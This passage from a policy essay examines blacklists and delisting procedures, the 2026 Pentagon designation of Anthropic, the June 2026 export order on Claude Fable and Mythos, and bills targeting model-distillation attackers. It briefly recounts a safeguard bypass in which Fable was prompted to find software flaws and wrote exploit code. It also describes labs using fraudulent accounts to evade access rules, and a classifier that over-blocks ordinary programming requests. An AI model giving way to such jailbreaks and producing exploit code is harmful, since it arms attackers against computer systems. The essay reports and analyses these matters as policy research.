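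A federal judge in Washington upheld OFAC's separate listing of Kadi in 2012. The rules on evidence explain much of the difference between that ruling and the European one. An American agency can show its classified file to the judge alone, and needs to persuade the judge only that its conclusion was reasonable. The European Commission had no file to show because it had relied on the UN's summary. An AI provider that refused everyone on another provider's list would also have no file to show if a court asked it to justify a ban.

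The Security Council responded to this kind of criticism in December 2009 by creating an Ombudsperson for the Al-Qaida list, which now also covers Islamic State. The Ombudsperson assesses whether there is now a "reasonable and credible basis" for the listing. This involves four months of gathering information from governments and then two months of dialogue with the petitioner, and the Ombudsperson can extend each stage by two months.

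The Ombudsperson can only make recommendations, but since 2011 a recommendation to remove a name has taken effect after 60 days unless all fifteen members of the committee agree to keep the name or one of them refers the case to the full Security Council. About two in three completed petitions have succeeded. That is a high rate for a list that once had no independent review, though people with strong cases were probably the most likely to petition. By the end of the 2010s the process had removed more than fifty people and 28 organisations. The UN removed Kadi, one of the petitioners, in October 2012, and OFAC followed two years later.

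### How long it takes to get off a list

| List | Who decides a request | Time | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|
| US debarment | The agency's debarring official | About ten weeks from notice to decision if nobody extends it; the exclusion usually ends within three years | Ordinary review in federal court |
| SDN List | OFAC | No deadline | Very deferential |
| Entity List | Committee of four departments | 30 days to vote after the chair circulates the request | Very limited |
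| UN Al-Qaida and Islamic State list | UN committee, after the Ombudsperson's report | Six to ten months for the Ombudsperson's work, then the committee's | None at the UN |
| EU sanctions | Council of the EU | Periodic review, typically every six or twelve months | Full review by EU courts |

A debarred firm's exclusion has an end date, and the firm can ask for early release. Someone on the SDN List stays there until OFAC acts. They can petition OFAC, arguing that the listing was wrong or proposing a remedy, such as resigning from a company or selling shares. OFAC may reply with one or more questionnaires. According to its guidance, OFAC makes hundreds of removals a year, but these include people who have died or whose sanctions programme has ended, so the total doesn't show how likely a petition is to succeed.

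Large companies with concessions to offer can get off a sanctions list faster. The En+ group, whose listed owner agreed to cut his stake, was removed from the SDN List in about nine months.

A majority of the committee can add a company to the Entity List, but removing one takes a unanimous vote, so a single department can keep a company listed. Congress also exempted export control decisions from the statute that people normally use to challenge federal agencies, which leaves listed companies with mainly constitutional claims. In practice, a company gets off the list by changing how it operates. The Commerce Department listed Sandvine, a network technology company, in February 2024 because its products had helped Egypt censor the web and monitor critics. It removed Sandvine that October, after the company had replaced its leadership and begun to withdraw from undemocratic countries.

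EU judges examine the evidence more closely than American judges do, but they aren't quick. The EU sanctioned the Russian businessmen Petr Aven and Mikhail Fridman in February 2022, and the General Court annulled their original listings in April 2024. By then the Council had renewed the sanctions in later decisions that the judgment did not cover, so both men remained on the list.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

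In 2026 an AI company, Anthropic, was itself the excluded party. This account comes mostly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

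On 24 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, the Pentagon would list it as a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it.

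Mondaq's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Anthropic received two formal letters on 4 March. The letters relied on different laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that the 2018 law lets an excluded company challenge its exclusion in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the notice.

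| | Section 3252 (passed in 2010) | Supply Chain Security Act (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Notice to the company | Not required by the statute | Notice and 30 days to reply, unless the matter is urgent |
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Struck down on 27 August 2026 | Upheld on 25 September 2026 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to due process. She cited the *Constantineau* liquor-notice case and the Hesai ruling in concluding that the designation damaged Anthropic's reputation and took away its right to compete for contracts. She then considered the Mathews factors.

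The risk of a mistake was a strong reason to require notice. The Pentagon's entire rationale was a four-page memorandum that an official wrote one business day after Hegseth announced the result. The main concern in it was that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic gave the court undisputed evidence that it can't access a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the government dropped the point. If the Pentagon had sent Anthropic the memorandum first, the company could have corrected the error in a letter. Instead, it learned the reasons only after it sued.

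Lin saw no urgency on the government's side of the balance, because the Pentagon controls when it installs a new version of Claude and tests each one first. Secrecy was no obstacle either, because the government had filed the whole record publicly.

Lin also found that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252, which concerns sabotage and subversion, not open disagreement over contract terms. The risk assessment should have come from the Pentagon's intelligence under secretary, but the official negotiating with Anthropic wrote it. The day after the designation, he told the company in writing that the two sides were "very close". Lin concluded that the government was retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to stop contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

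The D.C. Circuit, by contrast, declined in April to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act while the case went on. The judges compared a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judicial interference in military procurement during an active conflict, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

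CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) describes the court's reasoning. CCIA, a technology trade association, supported Anthropic in court. Anthropic had argued that the 2018 Act targets hostile actors, but the majority held that the Act requires no bad motive, so the Pentagon could look at "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Henderson, dissenting, read the Act as covering deceptive and deliberately subversive conduct. She warned that the majority's reading makes a contractor a security risk simply for being willing to enforce licence terms that the Pentagon considers too restrictive.

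The wording of the two laws explains part of the disagreement, since "any person" is wider than "an adversary". But the judges also disagreed about deference. Lin accepted that courts owe the government deference but still asked what evidence connected Anthropic's position to sabotage. The majority in Washington left the Secretary to decide which AI risks to accept, and allowed him to act immediately on grounds of urgency. The ruling on urgency is hard to reconcile with the Hesai decision five weeks earlier, in which the same court required advance notice because the government had shown no specific need to skip it. The evidence of urgency was also weak, because the Pentagon was still trying to sign a contract with Anthropic while excluding it.

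On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

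Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from the President's government-wide ban and from Hegseth's ban on dealings with contractors, but the designation under the 2018 Act still keeps Claude out of Pentagon work. During the California case, the government conceded that contractors could keep using Claude in work for other customers, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

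Anthropic had lawyers, access to two courts and a 59-page ruling in its favour, but nine months after the designation it still didn't know whether all of it would be overturned. A person who loses a chatbot account has far fewer means to challenge the decision.

### What private providers owe banned users

The Constitution restrains governments, not companies, however important their service is. In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* (1974), a private electricity company with a partial monopoly had cut off a customer without a hearing, and the Supreme Court held that due process did not apply. Four years later, in *Memphis Light v. Craft*, it held that a city-owned utility had to tell customers how to dispute a bill before disconnecting them. The services were equally essential, so the difference was who owned the utility. An American court would almost certainly treat an AI provider like Metropolitan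 Edison.

A user's remaining protection is the contract, but a provider's terms usually let it close an account on broad grounds, and American courts have generally sided with social media companies when users sued over bans. A provider still has to keep its promises. If its terms offer an appeal and nobody reads the appeals, a regulator could call that deceptive.

European consumer law gives users more protection. Courts can strike out unfair terms, such as one that lets a company end an open-ended contract without reasonable notice when it has no serious grounds. In 2021 Germany's highest civil court threw out Facebook's terms on removing posts and suspending accounts. It held that Facebook must tell users before suspending them, give reasons and reconsider after hearing their reply. The judges were balancing Facebook's freedom to run its business against its users' freedom of expression,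 so they might give less weight to the interests of a chatbot user who publishes nothing.

Data protection law can require a company to explain why it excluded someone. Under the GDPR, a person can ask a company for the data it holds about them and should normally get an answer within a month. If a machine made a significant decision about them, they can also ask how it was made. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeals court applied this to drivers whom Uber had cut off for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company can't refuse an explanation just by claiming trade secrets. It has to show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

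A banned user in the EU could rely on these rulings to ask what "a large number of signals" meant. The provider could reply that a person had made the decision, or that losing access to one chatbot is not a significant effect. The second argument might well succeed if the user had only a free account.

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to the debarment rules. It requires companies that store information for users to give reasons when they suspend an account over content that is illegal or breaks their terms. They must state the facts, the rule the user broke, whether software was involved, and how to challenge the decision. Online platforms, which also spread users' content to the public, must accept complaints for six months and may not leave them entirely to software. Their users can then take the dispute to a certified outside body. Small companies are exempt from the platform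 rules.

It is unclear how much of this applies to a chatbot. A provider stores conversations, so it arguably has to give reasons, but it doesn't publish those conversations, so the complaint rules may cover only features such as shared pages. The Act also doesn't require companies to give reasons to senders of deceptive bulk commercial content.

### Officials who press companies to drop customers

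Private bans sometimes result from government pressure. In 2018 Maria Vullo, who regulated New York's banks and insurers, was investigating insurance sold to members of the National Rifle Association (NRA). The NRA alleged that she told the insurance market Lloyd's she would be lenient about other violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. She also publicly urged banks and insurers to reconsider their ties with the NRA, and several insurers cut theirs.

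In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) the Supreme Court held unanimously that, if the allegations were true, Vullo violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade companies to drop it, but they may not threaten the companies in order to punish or suppress the group's speech. To tell persuasion from coercion, courts look at the official's power over the company, the wording and tone of the message, whether the company took it as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

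An official can safely warn an AI provider that a ransomware gang is using certain accounts, because the provider can check the claim and decide for itself. But asking the provider to ban an activist while mentioning a pending licence decision looks a lot like the alleged conversation with Lloyd's.

A banned user would find it hard to rely on the ruling in NRA v. Vullo. It protects speech, so it would not help someone whom officials wanted banned for hacking. The user would also need to know that an official had intervened, and a ban notice is unlikely to mention it. Even the NRA got little from its victory. In 2025 an appeals court ruled that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough in 2018.

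### Due process for access to models

Legislators can require private services to provide procedural protections that the Constitution does not. Many American states regulate when private utilities may disconnect a household. Britain requires banks to give most customers 90 days' notice and specific reasons before closing an account opened since April 2026, with exceptions where the bank suspects serious crime. The case for similar rules for frontier models is that they are becoming as hard to do without as a bank account. Few companies sell them, a programmer may depend on one for work, and a mistaken ban can cut off an entire firm. If providers begin to share bans, a banned customer can't simply switch to another provider.

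Providers can reply that they have to act fast. The attack through Larkfield's account lasted nine days, while a contractor gets 30 days to answer a proposed debarment. Detailed reasons would also show an attacker which behaviour to change. A banned user can usually still turn to a competitor or an open-weight model.

The need for speed justifies acting before a hearing, but a hearing must still follow. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York racing officials had suspended a trainer for fifteen days after his horse failed a drug test. The Supreme Court held that they didn't have to hear him first but did have to offer a prompt hearing afterwards. The state's rules fell short because he might have served the whole suspension before anyone decided his case. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988) the Court accepted a wait of up to 90 days for a suspended bank president, partly because a grand jury had already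 indicted him.

An AI provider could likewise let the wait depend on the strength of the evidence. If only a classifier has flagged the account, a person should look at it within a few days. If investigators have traced stolen patient records through it, a few weeks would be reasonable. Federal contracting rules allow a suspension to last twelve months before legal proceedings begin, which is far too long for a firm whose software depends on the model.

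| | Notice before any action | Immediate permanent ban | Immediate suspension, then prompt review |
|---|---|---|---|
| If an attacker controls the account | The attack continues | The attack stops | The attack stops |
| If the provider is mistaken | The customer loses nothing | The customer loses access until an appeal succeeds, if one exists | The customer loses access for days or weeks |
| What an attacker learns | That the provider has noticed, in time to adapt | Little | Little, if the notice leaves out detection methods |

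The *Al Haramain* court's idea of an unclassified summary would deal with much of the secrecy problem. A provider could tell Larkfield that between two given dates someone on Larkfield's account had asked for code to steal hospital passwords, without revealing how it detected the request. Larkfield would then know which logins to check, and an attacker would learn nothing new.

Someone other than the original investigator should review the decision. Lin criticised the Pentagon for taking its risk assessment from the man who was negotiating with Anthropic. Anthropic's Safeguards Team both enforces the company's usage policy and decides appeals. An outside reviewer could see the confidential evidence and recommend an outcome, much as the UN Ombudsperson does, without the provider having to show the user any of it.

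The work would be manageable if full reviews were limited to users who appeal. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and spending fifteen minutes on each would have occupied about 110 full-time staff. A company of its size could afford that, though fifteen minutes would not be enough for a case like Larkfield's.

A provider that warns others about a suspended account should also put an expiry date on the warning, so that a customer it later clears doesn't stay locked out elsewhere if no one sends a correction.

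## Government lists and orders aimed at model access

AI providers decide most bans themselves, but US law already forbids them to serve certain customers. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to deny all foreigners worldwide access to two of its models. Members of Congress have since proposed a public list of foreign companies that copy American models.

### What US law already forbids

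Sanctions impose the clearest duty. Access to a model is a service, and US persons may not provide services to anyone on the SDN List, so an American provider can't give a listed person even a free account. OFAC can fine a company that didn't know whom it was serving, though it is more lenient with companies that made a serious effort to screen their customers.

Congress exempted trade in "informational materials", such as books and films, from most sanctions. OFAC applies the exemption only to works that already exist, not to works made to a customer's order. A chatbot writes each answer on request, so the exemption probably doesn't help a provider much.

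Export controls are less clear. They cover goods, software and technology that leave the country, and technology shown to a foreigner inside it (a "deemed export"). Someone who uses Claude through a website never receives the model, because its weights stay on a server. BIS advised cloud companies in 2009 that renting out computing capacity was not in itself an export. But a model's answer may be one if it contains controlled technical information, such as details of a missile guidance system. Whether access counts as an export before the model produces such information is unsettled.

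If the Treasury puts a Chinese laboratory on the SDN List, every American provider has to refuse to serve it. Putting it on the Commerce Department's Entity List would require suppliers to get a licence to send it chips, but a provider might still lawfully sell it a chatbot subscription.

Two other measures concern computing power rather than model access. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who train large models that could help in cyberattacks, much as Egan and Heim had suggested. The proposal was still not final in January 2025, when President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind it. This removed the basis for the training reports, but the older order, on identity checks, remained in force. A November 2026 rule deals with remote access to advanced chips.

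### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of partners who used it to defend computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government then learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They prompted the model to find several software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

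At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies it as an "is-informed" letter, which the department uses to tell a particular company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The letter immediately required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Mayer Brown calls this an unprecedented extension of export controls to AI models and to providing access to them.

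Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

Collecting passports would not have solved the problem quickly. Export rules generally treat permanent residents as US persons, so an Indian citizen with a green card could lawfully have kept using Fable, even though her passport would have suggested otherwise. Business accounts would have been even harder to screen, because a company may send requests on behalf of thousands of employees and customers. Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they now need controls based on nationality.

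The government gave two related reasons. Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that officials also feared hostile actors could "jailbreak" the models, or bypass their safeguards.

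The order was much broader than either fear, since it shut out all foreigners, including a nurse in Toronto and Anthropic's own foreign engineers, along with Chinese military intelligence. But a narrower order might not have worked, because Chinese laboratories had already used thousands of fraudulent accounts to get around Anthropic's regional rules. A list of forbidden military users would have stopped few who were willing to lie. The broad order was crude, but it didn't require the government to know who was behind each account.

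In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern and that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. It also argued that the jailbreak was narrow, and that recalling models over findings like this one would essentially halt new releases across the industry. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said it should do so under a statute that sets out a fair and transparent process.

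Anthropic's later tests support its point about the evidence. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could reproduce the exploit, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it named the models, so others could repeat the comparison. The tests don't resolve the wider concern that someone might find a more powerful jailbreak, which Anthropic expects to happen eventually.

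The legal basis was also doubtful. An essay in the Harvard Law Review's blog series on executive power discusses the theory that a model's answers could be deemed exports. Lutnick's letter did not identify any controlled information in those answers. It restricted the models themselves, and BIS has said that potential access to technology is not by itself a release of it. The department could in principle have put the models in a category on its list of controlled items, but the essay calls this unlikely on the available information. A Biden administration rule created a category for model weights, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

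Lawmakers questioned the order within a week. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) told Lutnick that the order appeared to be a significant new use of export control powers, with consequences for the whole American AI industry. At a later hearing, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the order had not been reviewed by other agencies and had not needed to be, according to S&P Global (2026). By contrast, adding a single company to the Entity List takes a majority vote of a committee drawn from four departments.

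### Return by approved list

The government first restored access through a list of approved users. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that he had considered the risk of diversion and found the safeguards appropriate for certain trusted partners. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex to the letter, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Bove counts more than 100 US companies and federal agencies on the list. Fable 5, the version for the general public, remained unavailable.

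Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that the exemption also covered the approved organisations' foreign employees. Two weeks earlier, the government had based access on nationality. Now a Chinese citizen at an approved bank could use the stronger model, while an American with an ordinary subscription could not use the weaker one. The government was relying on the organisations to know their own staff, as vetted access programmes do.

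According to Semafor, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on the same day to a short list of partners that the government had approved. For a few days, the newest models from both companies were available only to organisations acceptable to the US government. The government was therefore keeping a list of organisations allowed to use the models, rather than a list of those excluded.

Such a list raises its own fairness problem. A security firm that the government leaves off loses business to approved competitors, but it can't show that officials accused it of anything, because they may never have considered it. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, also thought the partial return left important matters open.

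The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. The model had been available for three days before the order and was then unavailable for more than two weeks.

Anthropic made concessions to reach this outcome. It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report in more than 99 percent of cases, but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic also promised the government computing power for joint research and earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards.

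Anthropic also promised to notify officials quickly of significant misuse and to show them its threat intelligence reports before publication. This would give officials a regular source of evidence for adding people to sanctions lists, but Anthropic's published promises don't give the people in those reports a chance to respond.

Neither the order nor its withdrawal gave users any procedure. The government addressed its letter to Anthropic, and customers who lost access were not parties to it. Anthropic had little chance of winning in court because export control decisions are hard to challenge. It negotiated instead, and got its models back probably sooner than a court would have ruled.

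### The accusation against Moonshot

*White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (Johnson, 2026) reported on 22 July, three weeks after Fable 5 returned, that a senior White House official had accused Moonshot AI of covertly distilling Fable to build its new model, Kimi K3. Anthropic had accused Moonshot and two other Chinese laboratories of similar conduct in February. The official's accusation raised the prospect of US sanctions against Moonshot.

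The public had been able to use Fable 5 for only about 24 days in total. If the official was right, Moonshot gathered its material in that time, although Anthropic's rules already barred it and Anthropic had been watching for this.

Sanctions on Moonshot would affect Anthropic less than others, because Anthropic already refused Moonshot. Other American AI providers and cloud companies would have to do the same, and American customers could not pay Moonshot for its models.

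The White House's science and technology office had already issued a memorandum on distillation in April. It committed the government to warn companies about attackers and to explore ways to hold them accountable, but did not specify any measures, according to *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. The next step after the accusation came on 5 August, when four senators from both parties introduced a bill that would make sanctions compulsory in cases like Moonshot's.

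### Two bills for a list of model extractors

The Senate bill, S. 5252, is the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act of 2026*. It builds on a House bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283), which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced on 15 April. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the House bill 43 to 0 a week later. The committee also moved the leading role from the State Department to the Commerce Department, according to IAPS.

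In June, Huizenga tried to add his bill to the annual defence bill. The comparison below uses his proposed text, from the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), as the House version.

Both bills punish "model extraction attacks". An attack is the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities in order to replicate, develop, train or improve another model, where the extraction does at least one of the following:

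- gets around access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions;
- uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials;
- breaks terms of service that specifically forbid using the model's outputs to train another model.

The last condition lets private companies determine much of what counts as an attack. If two firms did the same thing with two American models and only one provider's terms forbade it, only one firm would have committed an attack. There is also no minimum size, so the Shanghai researchers who trained a model on a few thousand of OpenAI's answers might count as attackers alongside MiniMax, with its millions of exchanges.

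An attacker does not have to be Chinese or Russian under either bill. Both cover anyone located in a "country of concern" or controlled by a company based there, as well as any other foreign person who carries out an extraction attack. If a start-up in Lyon pays for Claude under its own name and uses 2,000 answers to train a customer service model, against Anthropic's terms, either bill, read literally, would treat it as an attacker.

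The bills apply only to foreign persons, so American companies are exempt. They also cover only attacks that aim to copy a model, so a foreign gang that used Claude to write ransomware would not appear on this list.

A provider can see what a user asked but rarely what they did with the answers. Both bills therefore allow officials to infer the user's purpose from circumstances including the volume, pattern and timing of requests, their concentration on particular capabilities, coordination between accounts, and correlation with the development of another model.

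Anthropic relied on the same kinds of clues against MiniMax in February. But an innocent business could match most of the circumstances. For example, a foreign company that tests AI models for clients might send the same hard programming questions from many accounts on the day each new model comes out, without training anything. The bills do not set a standard of proof or require officials to consider an innocent explanation.

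**Account resellers.** A "fraudulent account network provider" is a foreign person who knowingly and intentionally supplies access to accounts that let persons of concern evade a provider's location restrictions. The definition does not require distillation. Since every foreign person located in China counts as a person of concern, a Chinese transfer station that served only students would meet the definition. Both bills protect services, such as VPNs, that disguise a user's location for free expression, as long as they do nothing more.

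The assessment has a gap because it covers only resellers who are themselves persons of concern. An independent reseller in Vietnam that sold accounts to Moonshot would not be covered unless officials could show that it was acting under the direction or control of a company in a country of concern, or was extracting capabilities itself.

The Commerce Department would have 180 days after enactment to identify attackers and resellers, and 210 days to report to Congress. If the Senate bill became law on 1 January 2027, the department would have to complete the assessment by 30 June and make the resulting additions to the Entity List by 30 July. It would also have to publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" on its website.

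The public list is narrower than its purpose suggests, because it covers only those who conducted or directed attacks in the past year. Resellers would normally not appear on it, although their names could be useful to an AI provider. The campaigns that Anthropic exposed in February 2026 would also be more than a year old by the time of that assessment.

The main difference between the bills is how much they leave to officials.

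| | House text, June 2026 | Senate BLADE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Committee decides by majority vote | Commerce must add every company identified as an attacker or as having facilitated attacks |
| Attacks that can lead to an Entity List entry | Apparently only those that officials identify after the first assessment | Those identified in the first assessment or later |
| Companies owned 50 percent or more by a listed company | Committee also votes on them | Commerce must add them too |
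| Blocking sanctions | President may impose them | President must impose them |
| Waiver | None | President may waive either measure after certifying the national interest to Congress |
| Public list | Published for up to five years | No stated limit on publication |
| Notice before listing | None | None |
| Procedure for removal | None | None |

The blocking sanctions would work much like an SDN listing, with exemptions for food, medicine and humanitarian aid. The 50 percent test would apply to this group of companies regardless of what happens to the suspended Affiliates Rule.

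Only the sanctions would clearly require every American provider to refuse an attacker, because remote use of a model may not count as an export. Under the House version, a laboratory could therefore be on both the public list and the Entity List and still buy access from any willing provider.

### No notice and no way off

Neither text requires the government to tell a company that it is about to be listed, show it any evidence or consider its reply. The Senate bill sets the deadline for adding companies to the Entity List only 30 days after the deadline for the assessment, and an American contractor gets 30 days just to respond to a proposed debarment.

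Existing procedures would give listed companies some recourse. They could petition OFAC to end the sanctions and ask the Entity List committee to remove them, which requires a unanimous vote. But the Senate bill orders Commerce to add every identified attacker without saying when the entry should end, so officials might doubt that they could remove a company that had since reformed. No existing procedure covers the new public list. The Senate's waiver wouldn't let companies contest a mistaken listing either, because the President could use it to serve the national interest, not to correct a false accusation.

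Courts would help some companies more than others. The D.C. Circuit held in *People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran v. Department of State* (1999) that a foreign organisation with no property or presence in the United States has no constitutional right to due process. A Chinese laboratory with an American subsidiary or bank account could demand notice and the unclassified evidence, as Hesai did. The start-up in Lyon, whose only connection to the United States is a Claude subscription, might not be able to.

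The evidence would probably come largely from the providers, who compete with the companies they accuse. Both bills would set up a confidential channel for providers to report attacks to the Commerce Department, which would need their permission to publish their confidential information on the list. A company might learn from a public website that the US government had accused it of theft, without learning which accounts or requests had led to the accusation.

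Commerce could improve the procedure by sending a company a summary of the evidence and allowing it a month to reply before publishing its name. This wouldn't have to delay urgent action, since the provider can close the accounts itself. It would also help catch mistakes, such as confusing a laboratory with a legitimate firm that bought accounts from the same reseller.

### Where the bills stand

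Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026. Huizenga's attempt to use the defence bill seems to have failed in the House. The House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, a guide to the floor amendments, lists only one amendment from him, on missile technology for Australia and Britain. MeriTalk reported that the House passed the defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, while the Senate's version was stalled.

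By mid-October the defence bill had two versions, one from the full House and one from the Senate Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). Congress still had not finished it on 17 November, when Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, urged lawmakers to pass it without provisions that he thought would hurt the American chip industry. Negotiators can add provisions late, so the bill remained a possible route for either list.

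A third, milder bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would have the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write voluntary guidance against distillation by entities from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, reported in October that NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that helps open models improve. The head of NIST could name particular entities of concern, but the bill as Johnson describes it relies on better defences rather than sanctions.

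### Arguments for and against listing

The main argument for listing is deterrence. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) argues that a laboratory that copies an American model gains a great deal and risks almost nothing, since it can replace closed accounts within hours. A provider can close accounts, but the government can also threaten the laboratory's access to chips, investors and foreign customers. The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) adds that distillation lets Chinese companies get around chip export controls by copying American models instead of training their own.

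To add a company to the Entity List, officials need only reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that it acts against US security or foreign policy interests. An article in Just Security argues that the published record on DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax already meets this standard. That may be right, but the record consists largely of accusations that outsiders can't check, so it is a better basis for an investigation than for a permanent listing that gives the company no chance to reply.

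Supporters disagree about how fast to move. Just Security proposes three phases. The government would first add the laboratories to the Entity List. It would then issue an executive order cutting them off from American cloud computing and sanctioning the individuals and resellers behind particular campaigns. If the laboratories had still not changed their conduct, it would impose full blocking sanctions on them. At each phase, the government would state what a laboratory had to do to reduce the pressure, such as dismantling its fraudulent accounts.

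The BLADE Act would impose the first and last of these phases almost together, unless the President waived one. Just Security warns that going straight to blocking sanctions would invite retaliation and give up the leverage that comes from gradual pressure. One advantage of the Senate's approach is that an administration seeking a trade deal with China couldn't quietly leave a laboratory off the list, because it would have to explain the omission to Congress. This concern is more than theoretical, since the Affiliates Rule was suspended as part of such a deal.

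American AI laboratories sell little in China, so Just Security expects Beijing to respond by restricting exports of critical minerals, as it has done before. That would hurt makers of electric motors and weapons, even though the dispute is about AI models. Companies that have built Chinese models into their products would also lose if sanctions prevented them from paying the developers.

Evasion would also weaken a listing. Just Security cites research by the risk intelligence firm Kharon showing that listed Chinese technology companies have set up new, unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks. The 50 percent test in both bills would partly address this, but only if someone knows who owns the new company.

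Critics also see hypocrisy in the campaign, since American companies trained their own models on other people's work. Authors, artists and media organisations are suing several of them for doing so without permission or payment. The cases do differ, because the Chinese laboratories used false identities to break terms they knew about, whereas most of the scraped material was openly available. But the bills would also punish a foreign firm that used its real name and merely broke a provider's terms.

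The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of legislation for Congress, expects the House bill to affect very few additional people and entities. CBO's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates the cost at $35 million through 2031, with five full-time employees to run the reporting system and write the reports.

Five people could plausibly build careful cases against a handful of laboratories. They could not keep up with the account resellers, so AI providers would still have to find the resellers' accounts themselves. IAPS points out that the House bill does not address the antitrust and privacy worries that discourage providers from working together to find them, and that federal agencies could keep using models from companies the government had listed.

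## What exclusion has achieved and what it has cost

Supporters of listing the laboratories that copy American models expect the threat of listing to deter copying. Economists have tested similar expectations about debarment and sanctions, and their results depend heavily on which effect they measured.

Exclusion can block the listed party's access to things such as public contracts and discourage similar misconduct by others. It can also harm people who did nothing wrong, such as a listed firm's staff. Evidence of one effect is easily mistaken for evidence of another. A listing might halve a company's revenue without stopping it from getting the chips it wanted or changing its rivals' behaviour.

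### Effects on listed firms

Brazil has some of the best data on debarment. From 2014, an anti-corruption law required every public body to report its debarments to a public register. Szerman (2022), in *The Employee Costs of Corporate Debarment in Public Procurement*, linked the register to employment records. She paired nearly 3,200 workplaces debarred between 2014 and 2016 with similar ones in the same state and industry, then compared how the two groups changed (difference-in-differences).

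Debarment made a workplace 4.7 percentage points less likely to bid for federal contracts and 6.1 points less likely to win one. Debarred firms therefore did less federal business, but the data leave out purchases by states and towns, so they don't show how fully the ban kept firms out of government contracts.

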